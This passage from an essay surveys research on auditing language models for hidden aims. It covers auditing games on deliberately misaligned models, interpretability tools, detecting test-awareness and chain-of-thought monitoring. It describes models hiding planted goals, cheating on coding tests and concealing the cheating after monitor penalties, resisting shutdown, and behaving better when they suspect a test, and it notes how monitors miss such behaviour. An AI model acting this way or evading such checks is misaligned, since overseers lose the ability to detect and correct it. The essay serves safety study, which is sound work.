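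This is encouraging, but four teams is a small sample, and the winners had both the weights and the training data. Someone who searched the training documents for anything odd might have found the fictional study without reading any activations.

Lindsey and colleagues later looked inside the same model, already knowing its aim. They found a feature that, in ordinary documents, was active almost only where the text mentioned the fictional study or the biases it described. They gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as a conversation between a person and an assistant, and the feature was active in all 100. Without that format, it was active in only one of them, a request for a poem. The model had apparently tied the biases to its role as an assistant, whatever the subject.

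Suppressing this feature and a few related ones cut the chance that the model would add a verse about the poem from about 48 per cent to about 12. When someone asked for a list of top law schools, the unaltered model went on to recommend calling 9-1-1 in 42 per cent of its answers and voting in 56 per cent. After the suppression, these rates fell to 6 and 0 per cent. The chocolate was a partial exception, because it came mostly from features that respond to recipes in general. The model had learned that habit separately, so a complete list of the features for its aim would not have explained all its odd behaviour.

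### Why a planted aim is an easier target

Players of an auditing game know there is something to find, so they can keep looking until they find it, but someone who audits a commercial model and finds nothing does not know whether to stop.

Planting an aim also leaves traces. Marks's team had described the aim in documents, so the model had a distinct concept of it and the auditors had a text to discover. If a model came to seek power because doing so happened to help on thousands of training tasks, there would be no such text. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow additional training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations. They think aims that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find.

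The models with planted aims are not very good at hiding them, either. Their makers penalised them for confessing, but nobody expects these models to understand their auditors and plan how to evade them, as Yudkowsky expects a dangerous system to do. Success in these games is therefore something like a minimum requirement for an auditing method. A method that fails to find a planted aim will probably miss an unplanned one too, but finding planted aims does not show that it would find unplanned ones.

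### AI auditors

In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that AI agents could play the same game many times from the same starting point, whereas a human team can play it only once because it then knows the answer. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the aim of Marks's model in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents often stuck to an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

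Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to winning. The researchers had developed the agents partly on this same game, which may have inflated the results. They also warned that planted behaviours may not be representative of behaviours in real models.

To make a harder and more varied test, Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each of many copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. One copy flattered users, another subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it, and then used either a milder or a stronger method to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An auditor running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated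 each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each audit ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI that wrote many varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI that set up many exchanges in which the model wrote the user's side | 53.2% |
| A second AI that wrote many varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
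| Summaries of conversations from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools, in the second to fourth rows, do not use the model's internals. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

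Altering the activations to make a model more honest made the audits worse, because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the auditor wasted time on them. False alarms are also a problem for item 25. All 56 models had a behaviour to find, so these results do not measure how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but were useful in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when people asked about specific legislation. With chat alone, the auditor identified this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects and succeeded in 8. With two of the prompting tools, though, it succeeded in 15.

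In another case, a model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder brought up a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is very close to the answer, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might do better, and such models existed by late 2026.

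Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing. This second group was not trained on documents that describe the behaviour, so it is probably closer to a model with an unplanned aim. On this group, no tool raised the auditor's success by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

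### What prompting finds, and what it misses

A prompting tool can find an aim only if the aim shows up in what the model writes. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested how much this matters using model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw in order to study it. The more often a model put its planted bias into words, the more often an auditor with only prompting tools found the bias, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be perfect).

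This also makes it easy to overrate tools that read activations. An auditor who uses one may succeed only because the model would have revealed its aim to anyone who asked a few more questions. *Pando* (2026) controls for this by comparing three kinds of test model: some explain their behaviour faithfully, some give no explanation and some give a false one. It compares each interpretability method with an auditor that sees only the same questions and answers. When the explanations were faithful, this auditor did at least as well as every method that looked inside the model.

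Interpretability should matter most for models that do not explain themselves honestly, which are the ones that worry Yudkowsky. The success of prompting in *AuditBench* is therefore a reason to test interpretability on models that are silent or lie well, rather than a good reason to abandon it. Researchers have built few such models.

Anthropic also tested whether its usual pre-release audit would catch a model that was sabotaging the company. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to do things like deleting data or giving Anthropic's staff unhelpful answers, and added two harmless models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher then had two hours to examine the results and labelled all five models correctly. He was more than 97 per cent sure about each saboteur, and put each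 harmless model's chance of being a saboteur below 50 per cent.

The automated auditor alone caught only one of the three. It had usually recognised sabotage in the individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. The human found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, and some wrote openly about their goal in their reasoning. The game therefore shows that the audit can catch a careless saboteur, but not whether it would catch one that tried to hide.

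### Following one computation inside Claude

The auditing games ask only whether someone can name a model's aim. Lindsey and colleagues tried to follow how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, arrives at a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper that sets out the method, demonstrates it on an 18-layer language model. For each prompt, the researchers work through these steps:

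1. They train a more readable substitute for the units that process each token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it had 30 million features, which, like those of a sparse autoencoder, are mostly inactive at any moment.
2. They run the substitute on the prompt and add a correction wherever its numbers differ from the real model's. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but they show how much the explanation leaves out. The attention patterns come unchanged from the real model.
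3. They calculate how strongly each active feature pushed on later features and on the answer, and draw the result as a graph. They remove parts that made little difference.
4. They group features with related meanings by hand.
5. They return to the real model, suppress or replace a group, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the graph describes the substitute. When the researchers replaced the Texas features in Amodei's Dallas example with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

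The researchers found, to their surprise, that Claude planned its rhymes when writing poems. They had thought it might improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, since it writes one token at a time. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, they inserted a different planned word, and the model ended the line with it 70 per cent of the time.

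They found such planning features in about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, Claude may not have planned, or the substitute model may have had no feature for the planned word. In the cases where they found planning, the model plans only a rhyme one line ahead, but they found this intention before it appeared in the text, which is the kind of thing nobody can do according to item 25.

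The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They do not explain why attention moves information from one place to another, which in some cases was the crucial step. When the method works, someone with practice usually needs one or two hours to get the overall picture, which is quick for research but very slow for checking a model that answers millions of people.

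Lindsey and colleagues warn that these tools could easily miss dangerous reasoning, so they would treat a search that found none as only modest evidence that the model was safe.

Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is plotting, and that the auditor's tools would reveal a quarter of plots and never raise a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance of a plot falls to 7.7 per cent. If the tools revealed 99 per cent of plots, it would fall to about 0.1 per cent. The real detection rate is unknown, since tools that work on a quarter of ordinary prompts may not reveal a quarter of plots.

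### Familiar concepts and strange methods

In item 33, Yudkowsky predicted that the contents of a language model would very likely be alien. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence for and against this.

Researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It mostly used the same features each time, with one group for smallness, another for opposites, and a few that tracked the language. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active for all three prompts. The researchers could also change each part separately. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features found with an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. The overlap between languages was largest in the middle layers, and larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. If this trend continues, models will rely on more general concepts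 as they improve, and people may find those easier to recognise.

Claude's method of adding is stranger. Asked for 36 + 59, it works on two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The table feature is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a journal citation where Claude has to predict the year of publication from the volume number. People don't do arithmetic this way, but they can understand it once someone explains it, as with the circles in Nanda's adding network.

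These results tell us less about alien contents than they seem to, because researchers publish the graphs they can make sense of and label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Anything truly foreign would end up among the prompts where the method failed or in the corrections that nobody can interpret. A good part of Claude's processing is understandable, which is evidence against item 33's sweeping language, but nobody knows how much of the rest could be understood with better tools. Lindsey and colleagues describe AI as "reminiscent of our own in some ways but entirely alien in others".

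### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a much faster method for reading a model's activations, called the "Jacobian lens". The lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later.

The researchers nudge an activation in a middle layer slightly and calculate how this changes the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts, so that the result reflects what the activation generally does and not what it does in one text. This gives one matrix J for each layer. For an activation h, the reading is:

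score for each token = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the model's own matrix for turning its final activations into token scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100.

To see why J matters, suppose a model has two numbers in each layer and a vocabulary of two words. In the final layer, the first number is the score for "fake" and the second is the score for "soup". An activation h in a middle layer is (0.2, 3). Someone who read it as if it were in the final layer would conclude "soup". But suppose the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers. Then J × h is (3, 0.2), and the softmax, without the rescaling, gives "fake" a probability of about 94 per cent. An earlier method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so works badly in the early layers.

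On real prompts, the lens gave words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the readings included "halfway" and "done". In alignment tests, the readings showed manipulation and panic that the model did not express in its output.

The researchers also tried the lens on two models with planted faults. In one that catered to biases in reward models, they found the words "reward" and "bias". In one inclined to write malicious code, they found "secretly" and "trick". An auditor who did not know the second model's fault would learn a lot from those two words. But both faults were planted, and the people who chose the examples knew about them.

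Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are noisy and mostly meaningless. The lens also works with single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several, though the researchers suggest extensions for this. Most of a model's features lie outside the workspace. A simple or well-practised harmful behaviour might not have to pass through it, though a complicated plot might, since Claude reasons badly without the workspace.

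This method is a biased test of item 33, because it can only output tokens from the model's own vocabulary. If a model had a concept that people have no word for, the lens would return the nearest words, and a reader might not notice that anything was missing.

### Models that notice they are being tested

An audit of a model's behaviour is less reliable if the model can tell it is being audited, because it may behave better than usual. Wiblin reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude can tell when someone is evaluating it and sometimes guesses exactly what the test is for. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output, so researchers have started to look for signs of that recognition inside the model.

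The workspace paper reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens during alignment tests. When the researchers removed these patterns, some models showed malicious tendencies they had otherwise concealed. This is the most direct use of interpretability against item 31's problem of a system that behaves well because it knows people are watching. But removing a concept also changes the model, so it is hard to be sure that the altered model behaves as the original would outside a test.

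Anthropic introduced another way to read activations in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the method as an improvement on tools such as sparse autoencoders, whose outputs need interpretation.

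These descriptions read like a person's thoughts partly for a reason unrelated to the model under study. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, explains that the researchers started the training with texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a model's thoughts would sound like, and that a penalty then preserved this style. Dubach says the training's only measure of success is how well the second model can rebuild the activation, so a description might be useful for rebuilding and still mislead a human reader.

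The method seems to help with auditing, though agents using it still failed in most attempts. According to Noqta, a technology site, they found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with under 3 per cent for other methods. Anthropic reports that they could succeed even without the model's training data, so they did not need the advantage that complicated the 2025 game.

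Anthropic also used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model. Noqta reports that the descriptions showed the model suspecting that it was being tested, without writing this, in about 16 per cent of tests involving destructive code and 26 per cent of prompts from a coding benchmark. The figure was under 1 per cent in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

This suggests that the signal tracks something real, because otherwise it would appear about equally often in both places. But benchmark problems differ from ordinary conversations in many ways, and some descriptions might reflect the style of a coding problem. A comparison with real programming sessions would be a better check.

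If the readings suggest that a model suspected a test in a quarter of the cases, its developers know to treat its good behaviour in those cases with caution. They can also make their tests more realistic and measure again. A system card, the safety document that developers publish with a model, can then report both what the model did and whether it seemed to think the situation was real. A low reading is weaker evidence than a high one, because the model may have suspected a test in a way the method does not capture.

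### Reasoning written out in words

Chain-of-thought monitoring needs none of these tools, because the model writes its reasoning in ordinary language that a person or another AI reads. Nanda told Wiblin that this was extremely convenient but very fragile.

His team had used it to investigate why some models resisted being shut down while solving mathematics problems, a result reported by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the models' chains of thought and found that they were trying to finish the problems, with no sign that they wanted to survive for its own sake. When he told the models that letting themselves be shut down was more important than finishing, they stopped resisting entirely. The team had planned to try more elaborate methods only if simple ones failed, so it ended the project there.

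A model's explanation of its reasoning can differ from what its weights compute. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95 from 36 + 59, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, but their graph showed the two paths described above. Claude had learned to explain sums from people's explanations and had learned to do them separately, through gradient descent, so its explanation did not have to match its method.

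A model can also start from an answer and write reasoning to fit it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it could not do in its head. They told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote out steps in which the cosine was 0.8, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5. On a problem it could do, the square root of 0.64, the graph matched the written steps, and Claude reached the right answer even when someone suggested a wrong one.

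Still, a model reads its chain of thought as it writes and uses it to continue, so it may be unable to solve a hard problem with many steps unless it writes some of them down. When a task requires this writing, a monitor has a good chance of seeing the important steps. The text may be incomplete or wrong, but a monitor can read it directly, unlike the weights and activations, which contain the whole computation but have no labels.

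The text may also become less readable. Nanda pointed out that o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, already abbreviated its reasoning, with notes such as "poly not work, try different". Developers could build models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which would end this kind of monitoring.

### Training against the evidence

In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported an experiment very close to the training that item 27 warns about, except that it used the model's chain of thought instead of its activations. During training, the model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and it often wrote in its chain of thought that it intended to. A second model could catch much of the cheating by reading these thoughts. When the researchers penalised the model for writing them, it still cheated in many cases but stopped mentioning it.

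The toy calculation for item 27 suggests this result when the bad behaviour is rewarded. Cheating earned high scores, so the penalty removed the evidence of cheating more readily than the cheating itself. The experiment is good evidence for Yudkowsky's mechanism, but its detector read text, and a penalty based on activations might not have exactly the same effect.

The researchers advised developers not to put strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought. In practice, the automated graders used in training would receive a model's answers and actions but not its chain of thought. Developers can then check the chain of thought for problems without having trained the model to make it look good. The drawback is that when they see a bad thought, they can't train it away directly and have to find out what in the training caused it.

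Hiding the chain of thought from the graders may not isolate it completely. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training on one can change the other. The workspace paper describes an example that its researchers consider useful. They trained a model to state ethical principles when it was interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the original situations without the interruption, even though they had not trained it on those. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed those patterns.

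This is also a counterexample to a strong version of the insufficiency claim, because the researchers learned something about how the model thinks and used it to make the model behave better. One respondent in the 2022 DeepMind survey had suggested something similar, using interpretability to supervise training.

Someone who takes item 27 seriously will be less pleased, because the lens measures what a model is disposed to say. Training a model to talk about honesty will make "honest" appear in the lens whether or not the model has become more honest, so the word is weaker evidence after such training. The change in behaviour is better evidence, but it covers only the situations the researchers thought to test.

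Keeping some methods out of training and using them only for checking may help less than it seems to, because the methods are not independent. Linear probes, sparse autoencoders, the lens and the written descriptions all use the same activations, so if a model learned to represent a plan in a form that one of them misses, several others might miss it too. An experiment could measure this by training a model against one method and counting how many planted aims the others still detect.

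## What has been proved about the limits of reading networks

The claim that neural networks cannot be read even in principle is about every possible tool, so only a proof could establish it. Auditing games can show only that today's tools miss a planted aim. Theorists have proved several limits on what anyone can find out about a program or a network. Most of these limits apply to every kind of AI, and some depend on cases that may never come up in training.

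### Deciding what programs do

Henry Gordon Rice published the oldest result in 1953. He proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "attack". Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, discards whatever P prints, and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word exactly when P eventually stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

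The theorem also applies to carefully handwritten programs, so it gives no reason to prefer them to trained networks. It also allows for a checker that answers correctly for nearly all the programs anyone cares about and gives no answer for the rest.

The theorem does not apply to a network that runs once on an input of limited size. Such a network does a fixed number of calculations and stops, and it has finitely many possible inputs, so somebody could in principle try them all. But even a small network has too many inputs for this to be practical. With 300 yes/no inputs, enough for a black-and-white picture 20 dots wide and 15 high, there are 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer that checked a billion billion cases per second would need about 6 × 10^64 years.

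Understanding a network can make this search unnecessary. For example, a single unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₃₀₀) outputs 0 only when all 300 inputs are 0, and that one rule covers all 2 × 10^90 cases. There are too many cases for testing to replace reading, but that doesn't settle whether reading is possible.

Language models now often work as agents that write and run code and store notes. Such a system can carry out more or less any program, so Rice's theorem applies to it about as well as to any real computer, whose memory is also limited. The same would be true of an agent with hand-written reasoning.

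### How complex a good predictor has to be

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a limit that concerns learning more directly, and Wyeth cited it in the dispute over easier alternatives. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) is about predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

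The proof builds a sequence of 0s and 1s that a given predictor always gets wrong. Each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the digits before it. For example, a predictor that guesses 0 first and then repeats the last digit it saw gets every digit of 101010… wrong.

A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to flip its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Otherwise, the sequence built to defeat it would be among those it can learn. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly more complex than n is enough.

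This holds for any predictor that a computer can run, including logic-based ones, even with unlimited time and data. It counts against the hope for a short, elegant program that can learn everything, but it is not specific to matrices.

The proof that some sequences can be learned only by complex predictors is also weaker than it looks as an argument that capable AI must be unreadable. A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. If a sequence starts with a million random digits and continues with 0s forever, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right about every digit after the first million. And the sequences that force a predictor to be complex are practically impossible to compute. Legg proved that one short program can learn every sequence whose first n digits some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. That covers any sequence that a real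 computer could produce. The short program works by trying all programs up to a certain length. By the hundredth digit it could need about 6 × 10^60 steps, so it is short enough to read but far too slow to use.

Legg's theorem shows that a very general predictor must be complex, in the sense that any complete description of it has a minimum length. It does not show that people could not understand the parts.

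His last theorem shows that in any consistent formal system that can express the claim "this predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n", there is a level beyond which nobody can prove such a claim, even when it is true. Legg estimated that for reasonable choices the level is around 1,000. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". This counts against the oldest plan in MIRI's circle, which was to work out the theory of a powerful AI before building it. But the property Legg showed to be unprovable is extremely demanding, and the theorem does not rule out proving more modest properties of a particular system, such as that it never sends a message without permission.

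*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) describes a 2025 theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. An exact explanation is itself a program, so if the shortest program that behaves exactly like the model is a billion characters long, no explanation of a million characters can be right about every input. Similarly, a one-page summary of a country's tax law will be wrong about some taxpayers, even though legislators wrote every line of the law. For safety, it matters which inputs the explanation gets wrong, and the theorem does not identify them.

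### Trees, single units and networks

The strongest mathematical support for the comparative claim comes from work on how long it takes to answer questions about a model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared decision trees, single units and ReLU networks that take yes/no inputs and give a yes/no answer. One of their examples is software that accepts or rejects papers for a journal. An author whose paper it has rejected might ask any of these questions:

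| Question about the model | Decision tree | Single unit | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would get the paper accepted? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Do these features settle the answer, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of features that settles the answer? | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
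| How many of the possible papers with these features would it accept? | Fast | Hardest (#P-complete) | Hardest (#P-complete) |

"Fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other labels name classes of problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most experts think none exists. On that assumption, networks are harder to question than trees in all four rows, and harder than single units in three rows and tied with them in the fourth. Between trees and single units, neither is easier overall. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that depth matters. Under a similar assumption, and with a limit on how many digits each weight has, the first question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

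Networks do badly because they can imitate any circuit of logic gates. For inputs that are 0 or 1, max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x", and max(0, x + y − 1) computes "x and y". Combinations of these two gates can make any other logic gate, and enough gates can make a circuit that multiplies.

Somebody could build a network that takes the binary digits of two numbers and outputs yes only if their product is 8,051. With seven digits for each number, it outputs yes for two of the 16,384 possible inputs, 83 × 97 and 97 × 83. If the target is instead the product of two secret primes of 300 decimal digits each, the network takes about 2,000 binary digits. Anyone who could find the smallest change to an input that turns a no into a yes would have found the secret primes, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

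But this network can be fully understood, and the last paragraph explained it. Someone can know exactly what it computes and still be unable to name an input that makes it output yes. The same is true of a hand-written program that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with a given number. The difficulty comes from the question and the function being computed, so it would remain if the network were not made of matrices.

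A decision tree could do the same job with fewer than 4,000 yes/no questions, and anyone could read the secret primes from its branches. But whoever wrote the tree would already have to know the primes. In other cases the tree is too big to write. A tree that checks whether an odd number of its 300 inputs are 1 needs a separate ending for each of the 2 × 10^90 possible combinations of inputs, whereas a chain of small XOR networks can do it with about 600 units. The table measures time relative to the size of the model, so questions about even this tree would count as fast to answer.

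This work gives the comparative claim only limited support. Questions about a tree are easier to answer than questions about a network of the same size, but a tree with the abilities of a language model would probably be far larger than the network. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. They point out that their results depend on which questions one picks, and that most definitions refer to human understanding, which they did not measure.

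### Many explanations for one network

Searching for circuits also takes a lot of computation. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how much in 2024, and Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, cite them for the conclusion that listing every possible circuit in a complex model is intractable. Twelve units have 4,096 subsets, which a researcher can test one by one, but the number doubles with every unit added, so researchers use methods that find a good circuit without checking every possible one.

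Méloux and colleagues asked whether a circuit that explains a network's behavior is the only one that does. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough to check exhaustively. They found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They also found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total.

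Unit a in the two-unit XOR network from the first section can be read in more than one way. Its values for the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. If every unit has to stand for a yes or a no, a means "x or y" if "yes" begins at 1 and "x and y" if it begins at 2, and both readings can fit into an explanation of XOR. The better reading is that a counts the ones, which cannot be expressed as a yes or a no. So part of the ambiguity probably comes from the limited vocabulary that Méloux and colleagues allowed.

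The rest of the ambiguity comes from spare capacity. XOR needs only two units, and the trained network had six. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the network had to learn up to four logic functions at once, which suggests that learning more functions leaves fewer alternative readings. These were experiments on tiny networks, not a theorem, and a language model has to learn far more.

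Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same thing in a real language model. They used a standard task in which a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" should end with "Anna". In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, they found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Each got every example right with everything else switched off, yet they shared only 96 connections. When they searched 20 times, only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits.

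Three connections alone were enough to get 86.7 per cent of the examples right. Yet the full model's accuracy hardly changed when Chen and colleagues removed any one of the three, and fell to about 31 per cent when they removed any two. An auditor who tested connections one at a time would have concluded that none of the three mattered.

They also proved that such duplicates must exist if each connection adds its own contribution, at least approximately, to the model's score for an answer, and the right answer wins by a clear margin. For example, 40 connections that each add between 0 and 1 have about 1.1 trillion subsets, but every subset's total lies between 0 and 40. If that range is divided into 40,000 steps of 0.001, at least one step must contain the totals of more than 27 million subsets. If a difference of 0.001 does not change the answer, all of these subsets give the same answer.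 The full proof also shows that some of the circuits barely overlap.

This argument applies equally to systems other than neural networks. A visa office might give applicants one point for each of 30 published criteria and accept anyone with ten points. An applicant who meets 20 criteria has 184,756 different sets of ten that would each have been enough, and some pairs of these sets share no criteria. The rule is still completely transparent. The best explanation of the decision is that she needed ten points and had 20, and no single set of ten criteria is the reason.

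The result does make it harder to check that a danger has gone. Disabling a circuit for deception may not remove the ability, because another circuit may do the same job. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found this kind of redundancy even inside very small groups of units. He altered 12 units at a time to change three small language models' answers to two-step questions. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two separate subsets of the 12 would each have been enough to change the answer, judging by the models' scores.

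However, Chen and colleagues used optimisation to pick connections that solve the task, which may have built a working circuit out of parts that the model normally uses in some other way. They argue that all their circuits are active in normal operation, but a circuit that can do the task alone is not necessarily what does it in the full model.

Whether this matters depends on what an explanation has to do, and researchers have not agreed on that. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". A definition can easily be too loose. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that under its own definition every circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, which is correct but useless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter test, under which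 an explanation is faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer, so matching the model's answers is not enough. Méloux and colleagues mention a more relaxed view, under which several explanations are acceptable if each one lets people predict and control the network.

The relaxed view is risky for an auditor when two explanations agree on every tested input but differ on the rest. Méloux and colleagues could test all four inputs of XOR, so they would have seen any difference in behaviour between their rival explanations, but nobody can test every input to a language model.

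### The worst case and the usual case

The hardness results about trees and networks concern the worst case. If most experts are right about these classes of problems, every method will be slow on some networks, but not necessarily on the ones people train. Barceló and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work and suggest looking for what makes a model easy or hard to interpret in practice.

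Problems that are hard in the worst case are often manageable in practice. Airlines schedule their crews and engineers check chip designs by solving problems that are NP-complete in general. Choosing the best weights for a network is also intractable in the worst case, yet people train language models. Gradient descent does not produce arbitrary networks. It is very unlikely to find a network that tests for two secret primes, because a nearly correct guess scores no better than a completely wrong one, which leaves no gradient to follow. Nanda found a short account of nearly everything the modular addition network did.

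No one has proved that the usual case is easy, either. An alternative to human reading is software that proves what a network will do for a whole range of inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such software on individual layers of GPT-2, but report that it does not yet scale to a full language model. This is a limit of current tools and may change.

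The worst case matters much more when somebody is trying to cause it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person can plant some behaviours in a network that are provably infeasible to detect. So a version of the in-principle claim is true for some specially built networks. Extending it to ordinary models would require showing that training can produce such undetectable behaviours without anyone intending it. Hubinger has suggested that a deceptive model might hide its own behaviour in this way, but nobody has proved that this is likely or ruled it out.
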